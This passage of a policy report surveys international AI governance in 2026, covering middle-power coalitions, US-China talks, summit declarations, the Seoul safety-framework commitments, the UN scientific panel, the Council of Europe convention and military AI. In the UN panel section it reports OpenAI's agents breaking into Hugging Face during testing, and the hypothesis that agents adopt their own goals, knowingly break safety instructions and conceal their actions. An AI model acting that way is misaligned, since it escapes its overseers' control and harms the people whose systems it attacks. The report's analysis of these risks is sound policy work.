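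Chinese developers may lose a lot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A host country's loss depends on how much of its capacity Chinese tenants rent. A country with few Chinese tenants loses almost nothing and may gain from cheaper computing if Chinese demand goes elsewhere. A country that planned its data centres around Chinese demand would have to find new tenants, most likely American cloud companies.

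The rule puts more pressure on hedging than the State Department's letter does, because it applies whether or not the host has signed anything. When the rule appeared, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had just agreed to cooperate on protecting sensitive technologies. The rule also indirectly weakens the Chinese side of a hedge, because middle powers that count on free Chinese models will wait longer for the next one if Moonshot releases models more slowly.

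### Why middle powers might not hold together

One argument against a lasting coalition is that its members want different things. Taiwan, which still participates in Pax Silica as a non-signatory, wants protection, while India wants access. Kazakhstan wants investment from everyone, France wants European suppliers, including its own, and the Gulf states want to host data centres. Most of these governments give low priority to limits on frontier models, so the United States can often give a government what it most wants without making concessions on AI.

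Bilateral pressure works because it is quick. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada cancelled the tax two days later. Other countries with similar taxes had no arrangement for sharing Canada's losses. A coalition on AI would need one, because a promise to stand together does little for a member facing a tariff on its cars unless the others agree beforehand to compensate it or retaliate.

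Such an arrangement is harder to write because "middle power" is loosely defined. Without an agreed list of middle powers, nobody can say which governments would owe compensation or which had broken the agreement. Pax Silica, by contrast, has a published list of signatories and a known convener. The Call for Control identifies 20 countries whose leaders endorsed it, but they accepted no duties towards one another.

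### Coalitions that have held

Smaller groups with a definite purpose have done better. The United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, in January 2017. The other eleven, including Japan, Australia and Canada, suspended about twenty provisions, mostly ones that Washington had wanted, and signed the rest in March 2018. The agreement survived because its members could still give one another the market access it promised.

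Canada also led the campaign for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Most of the world's states joined it, without the United States, Russia or China. They didn't need those three to take part because each state was giving up its own mines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia.

These cases favour the more modest plans for AI, such as common tests for products sold in members' own markets. A coalition that tried to guarantee access to frontier models, or to stop a training run in Texas, would have to stay united while its members went without something Washington could offer each of them separately.

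France's delay over Pax Silica is a smaller example of the same thing. Eight governments agreed on a narrow question, how much control they would keep over the Commission, and got an answer in three months. They didn't change Pax Silica itself, which they had no authority over.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks directly. In September 2026 Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, to keep an accident from becoming a security crisis. According to VOA, the mechanism wasn't operating by mid-November, and officials were relying on direct contact with their counterparts. Bessent said the two sides would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and how to share ways of testing advanced systems.

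Trump and Xi met there later that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to another VOA report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

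The similarity between Beijing's phrase and the Call for Control's theme is weak evidence of the Call's influence, since Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia belong to the same Asia-Pacific forum, but the talks on AI were between two governments.

As described, the incident channel would also leave other countries uninformed. If an American company's AI agents attacked a hospital network in Germany, the US government might have a procedure for informing China but not Germany. Middle powers therefore need their own reporting arrangements even if the bilateral talks go well.

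Middle powers are most likely to influence talks between the United States and China through testing. The two governments need measurements that both accept in order to share test methods, and neither will want to adopt the other's without checking them. Britain, Singapore and other members of the testing network have spent two years finding out why two laboratories get different scores from the same model. They could offer that work to both sides without asking to join the summit. They seem likely to have little influence on limits to training or military use, because the two leaders can agree on those without anyone else's models, data centres or consent.

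### What would settle the matter

Kazakhstan's position should become clearer first. If the State Department sends its letter and Kazakhstan leaves WAICO, other hedgers will know that the United States is serious. If Kazakhstan is still in both groups at the end of 2027 and has received American investment in its minerals, then a country with something to sell can evidently refuse to choose between the two.

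The Commerce Department's first licensing decisions will show how restrictive the data-centre rule is in practice. The most useful comparison would be between operators in the Gulf states and Singapore, whose governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, and operators in countries that did not sign. Easier terms for the signatories would reward alignment, and separate terms for each signatory would mean that Washington prefers to deal with its partners individually.

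Another long cut-off of frontier models would be the most direct test of cohesion. The G7 members could prepare now by agreeing that none will accept an exemption the others don't get. If they refuse to put that in writing while nothing is at stake, they are unlikely to agree to it in a crisis. If Washington and Beijing open their incident channel, its terms will determine whether a third country harmed by an incident is also warned.

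## What forums and bilateral deals have delivered

Whether or not Washington and Beijing open a channel for AI incidents, other governments will depend mostly on the arrangements they have made for themselves. Nearly all of these date from 2023 or later, but there is now enough of a record to judge their results. It helps to ask whether each arrangement is binding, who belongs to it, whether anybody checks compliance, and whether it has changed what any state or company does. The last question is the hardest to answer, because governments and companies often promise what they already planned to do.

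| Instrument | Binding? | Who is in it | Does anyone check? | Has conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | No | 28 countries and the EU at first, 90 countries and the EU by 2026 | No | Hardly, apart from side agreements on testing |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | No | 20 companies | Only independent groups | Yes, up to nine companies wrote their first safety framework |
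| UN scientific panel | No | 40 experts | Nothing to check | Too early to see |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | Open to all UN members | No | No sign yet |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | 20 states and the EU have signed, and only the EU has ratified | Not until it is in force | Little, since the EU relies on a law it already had |
| Declarations on military AI (REAIM) | No | Over 60 states in 2023 and in 2024, 35 in 2026 | No | No sign in how armed forces use AI |
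| Bilateral agreements | No | Two governments each | The partners themselves | Yes, where institutes ran tests together |

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, did not sign the Seoul Declaration in 2024, and signed again in Paris in 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. The United States signed in Seoul but refused in Paris. Britain also refused in Paris, complaining that the text avoided hard questions about national security. All three endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which commits them to almost nothing. Governments can sign or refuse these declarations from year to year without penalty, so a signature is weak evidence of what a government will do.

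The summits' useful results came from smaller deals that some participants made alongside the declarations. These results include developers' promise at Bletchley to give testers early access to their models, the International AI Safety Report and the network of testing institutes. At Seoul, companies also made the summits' only promises that outsiders can check by counting how many were kept.

### How many Seoul promises companies kept

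Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The companies promised frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025 that would explain what each company would do if a model crossed that company's threshold for intolerable risk. In extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

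By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that these six include all three Chinese signatories. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

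Companies from middle powers did no better than the rest. Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Canada's Cohere published frameworks, while Mistral, Samsung and the Abu Dhabi institute did not publish the ones they had promised. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral, France's best-known AI company, made a second set of safety promises when it signed the Paris Call in November, though it had not kept the first.

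Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there could have led to at most nine others. The timing suggests they did lead to some. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the days before the Paris deadline, and over half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

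The contents are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and most used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, which would let standards slip across the industry.

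These scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they approached a red line, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for tighter limits, and its reviewers grade harshly. Even so, the pledge to pause was the most valuable part of the deal for countries with no frontier developer, and it has proved the easiest part to withdraw.

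### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the preparations. A series of "Road to Geneva" events will let companies, researchers and campaigners contribute beforehand.

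The main event of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute in a year. The Swiss government also says that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political outcome, which is a sensible rule for a meeting that AI companies will want to attend.

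Albert Rosti, the Swiss minister who presented the plans for the 2027 Geneva summit, wants "stable and effective processes" for international talks, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). This aim is modest but addresses a real weakness, because the summit series has no permanent secretariat. Each host starts again with its own theme, and nobody is responsible for following up on the last host's promises. Experts at a round table advising on the summit also asked for tools that would remain useful afterwards, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, so the Swiss and Emirati governments could agree now to check the same list of commitments at both meetings.

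LaForge and Orr want the Geneva summit to set red lines for frontier development, but these are not among the official priorities. Switzerland was also not on the launch list of either the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Its government may prefer to look neutral as host, and it has left room to change the agenda as the technology develops.

### The UN's scientists and its Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. UN officials can't review or approve the panel's findings, but the panel may not recommend policies or cover military uses.

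The panel's preliminary report went to all 193 member states in July 2026. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said the panel included only findings that scientists broadly agreed on. She summed up the results as "the pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed".

The first thematic brief followed on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system.

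The panel offers two possible explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, in which case better isolation of test environments would prevent a repeat. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, a safeguard that works today may fail once an agent understands it well enough to plan around it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

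Two months is quick for a UN body, and the brief gives small states with no testing institute an assessment that neither OpenAI nor the American government wrote. There is little evidence that anyone has acted on it. António Guterres welcomed the brief and urged AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM. The Call for Control came out on the same day, so the brief can't have prompted it.

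The Global Dialogue's first meeting, in July, produced less. Its main result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Chatham House likes the plan because governments can do this technical work even while the great powers disagree. But Chatham House also accepts that the Dialogue can't bind the United States or China, and that it might be a lower priority for the new secretary-general after Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026.

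### The 118 states outside

In September 2024 a UN advisory body counted the members of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, the G20's AI principles and the Council of Europe's negotiations. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them, and that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven.

The number of UN members outside every initiative must have fallen, though nobody has published a new count on the same basis. The old count found 75 members in at least one initiative. Ninety countries have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and at least 15 of them were not among those 75, which leaves at most 103 outside. China's organisation, WAICO, may reduce the number further. The UN bodies make a bigger difference, because every member state can now speak in the Dialogue and receive the panel's reports.

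This has increased attendance more than influence. The initiatives that are easiest to join decide the least, and few of the 118 have gained a place in groups that test models or write standards. The panel's July report warned that many countries still can't evaluate the most advanced systems themselves.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The most formal instrument is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, negotiated it over two years. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, parties must ensure that AI systems do not undermine democratic institutions, and must set rules for transparency and oversight, including a requirement to tell people when content is AI-generated. They must also assess the risks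 that AI systems pose to human rights and give people a way to complain.

The convention has an opt-out for national security and does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release, so a government applying the convention to such a case would have to argue that the testing could cause such interference.

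States can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", which could amount to very little where a government has no AI law. Norway chose to apply the duties, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would rely on its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

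By late October 2026, more than two years after the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature, 20 states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU isn't a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the signatory states are members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification looks very unlikely under an administration that rejects global governance of AI.

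Ratification is always slow, but Portfolio suggests that governments may also be wary of the conference of parties that would begin work once the convention is in force. The conference could interpret the convention and gradually establish what other governments expect, though it would not be a court or impose penalties. The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but states have so far used it mainly to send a signal. Signing does carry one duty under the law of treaties, which is not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying it. But the only party so far was already writing and enforcing stricter rules of its own.

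### Military AI after A Coruña

The convention excludes defence and the UN panel excludes military uses, so other bodies have to deal with AI in war. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014 without agreeing on how to define them. The Netherlands and South Korea therefore started a separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which works through voluntary principles instead of a treaty.

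More than 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the outcome of the first conference, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed the outcome of the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states that attended signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), an analysis for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, attributes the fall to two worries. States fear accepting limits that their rivals ignore, and some hesitate to endorse principles that might later put them at odds with Washington or Beijing. The US military's 2026 AI strategy gives them reason to worry. It calls for putting frontier models into operational use within 30 days of public release, and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the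 risks of imperfect alignment".

Ariga doubts that another declaration would change this, and suggests that American allies use Pax Silica instead. Its members could agree on common requirements for testing, documentation and incident reports, and make them a condition for joining shared projects or selling to members' armed forces. South Korea and the Netherlands are part of both REAIM and the chip supply chain, so they could try to get safeguards into systems before deployment.

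A buyer's requirement is easier to defend than a law in a group whose leader dislikes regulation. But the United States is the largest buyer, and its strategy treats layers of review as a source of delay. Allied forces also depend on American software updates to keep their systems working, as Ariga notes of the F-35 fighter. Such requirements look most workable for data that allies pool, because a partner's badly kept dataset could corrupt a model that American forces also use.

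REAIM has had one diplomatic success. The Netherlands and South Korea took the issue of military AI to the UN General Assembly, which passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2. The resolution isn't binding, but it requested the views of all member states, including those that had never attended a REAIM meeting.

### Four bilateral agreements

| Agreement | What the partners promised | Money | What followed |
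|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, April 2024 | Joint tests, staff exchanges and common methods | Each institute's own budget | Joint tests of two models before release in 2024, and of China's Kimi K3 in 2026 |
| Britain and Canada, May 2024 | Staff exchanges, shared computing power and joint research priorities | Later, a research fund with other backers | Canada's institute backed Britain's Alignment Project, which had £27 million and about 60 research projects by February 2026 |
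| Britain and Singapore, November 2024 | Shared research, and common approaches to testing and standards | No fund of its own | The two led the two halves of the network's 2025 test of AI agents |
| Canada and Germany, February 2026 | More computing capacity, research and skilled staff, and less dependence on foreign suppliers | No shared fund | Little that can yet be measured |

The three British agreements led to publicly visible work largely because they name institutes that already have staff. It is harder to say how much of that work would have happened without them. Britain and Singapore both belong to the testing network, and would probably have run the exercise on agents without a memorandum. The agreement with Canada is the most likely of the three to have added something, because grants are funding research on how to keep AI systems under control, and Canada's institute is too small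 to run a programme of that size alone.

Canada and Germany are pursuing sovereign capacity, which is more expensive. Their ministers signed a declaration at the Munich Security Conference, but sovereign capacity needs budgets that a joint statement can't supply. Ten months is too soon to judge the declaration fairly, but the first test will be whether either government pays for computing power that the other can use.

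The American agreement produced the most important tests, but it gave Britain no right to access any model, so Britain could not enforce access when the White House delayed it in September 2026.

### Whether declarations prepare the ground for rules

Chatham House and Ariga both favour modest technical agreements over broad declarations, and the record of bilateral deals mostly supports their view. Two institutes that test a model together learn something they can use the following week. But these agreements last only as long as the stronger partner allows, and they reach few countries. None of the four includes a government from Africa or Latin America.

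The case for declarations depends mostly on the Seoul summit. Bengio said at the time that the companies' promises would need formal regulation behind them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some regulation has followed. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a safety framework. California now requires large developers to publish one, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Both sets of rules include many of the same elements as the voluntary documents, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

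The Seoul summit deserves only part of the credit. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act two months earlier. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one that September. The summit spread the practice from three companies to a dozen, which probably made it harder for other companies to tell regulators it was unworkable. The laws also carry over the documents' faults. A developer that faces a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep it vague, and it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

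The Seoul commitments worked better than the other declarations because they named the companies, the safety framework each had to write and the deadline for publishing it. That let a few non-profits check the results without government help. The New Delhi Declaration has 92 endorsers but contains nothing comparable to check. Switzerland could build on the Seoul commitments in June 2027 by asking the companies that still have no framework to set a date for publishing one.
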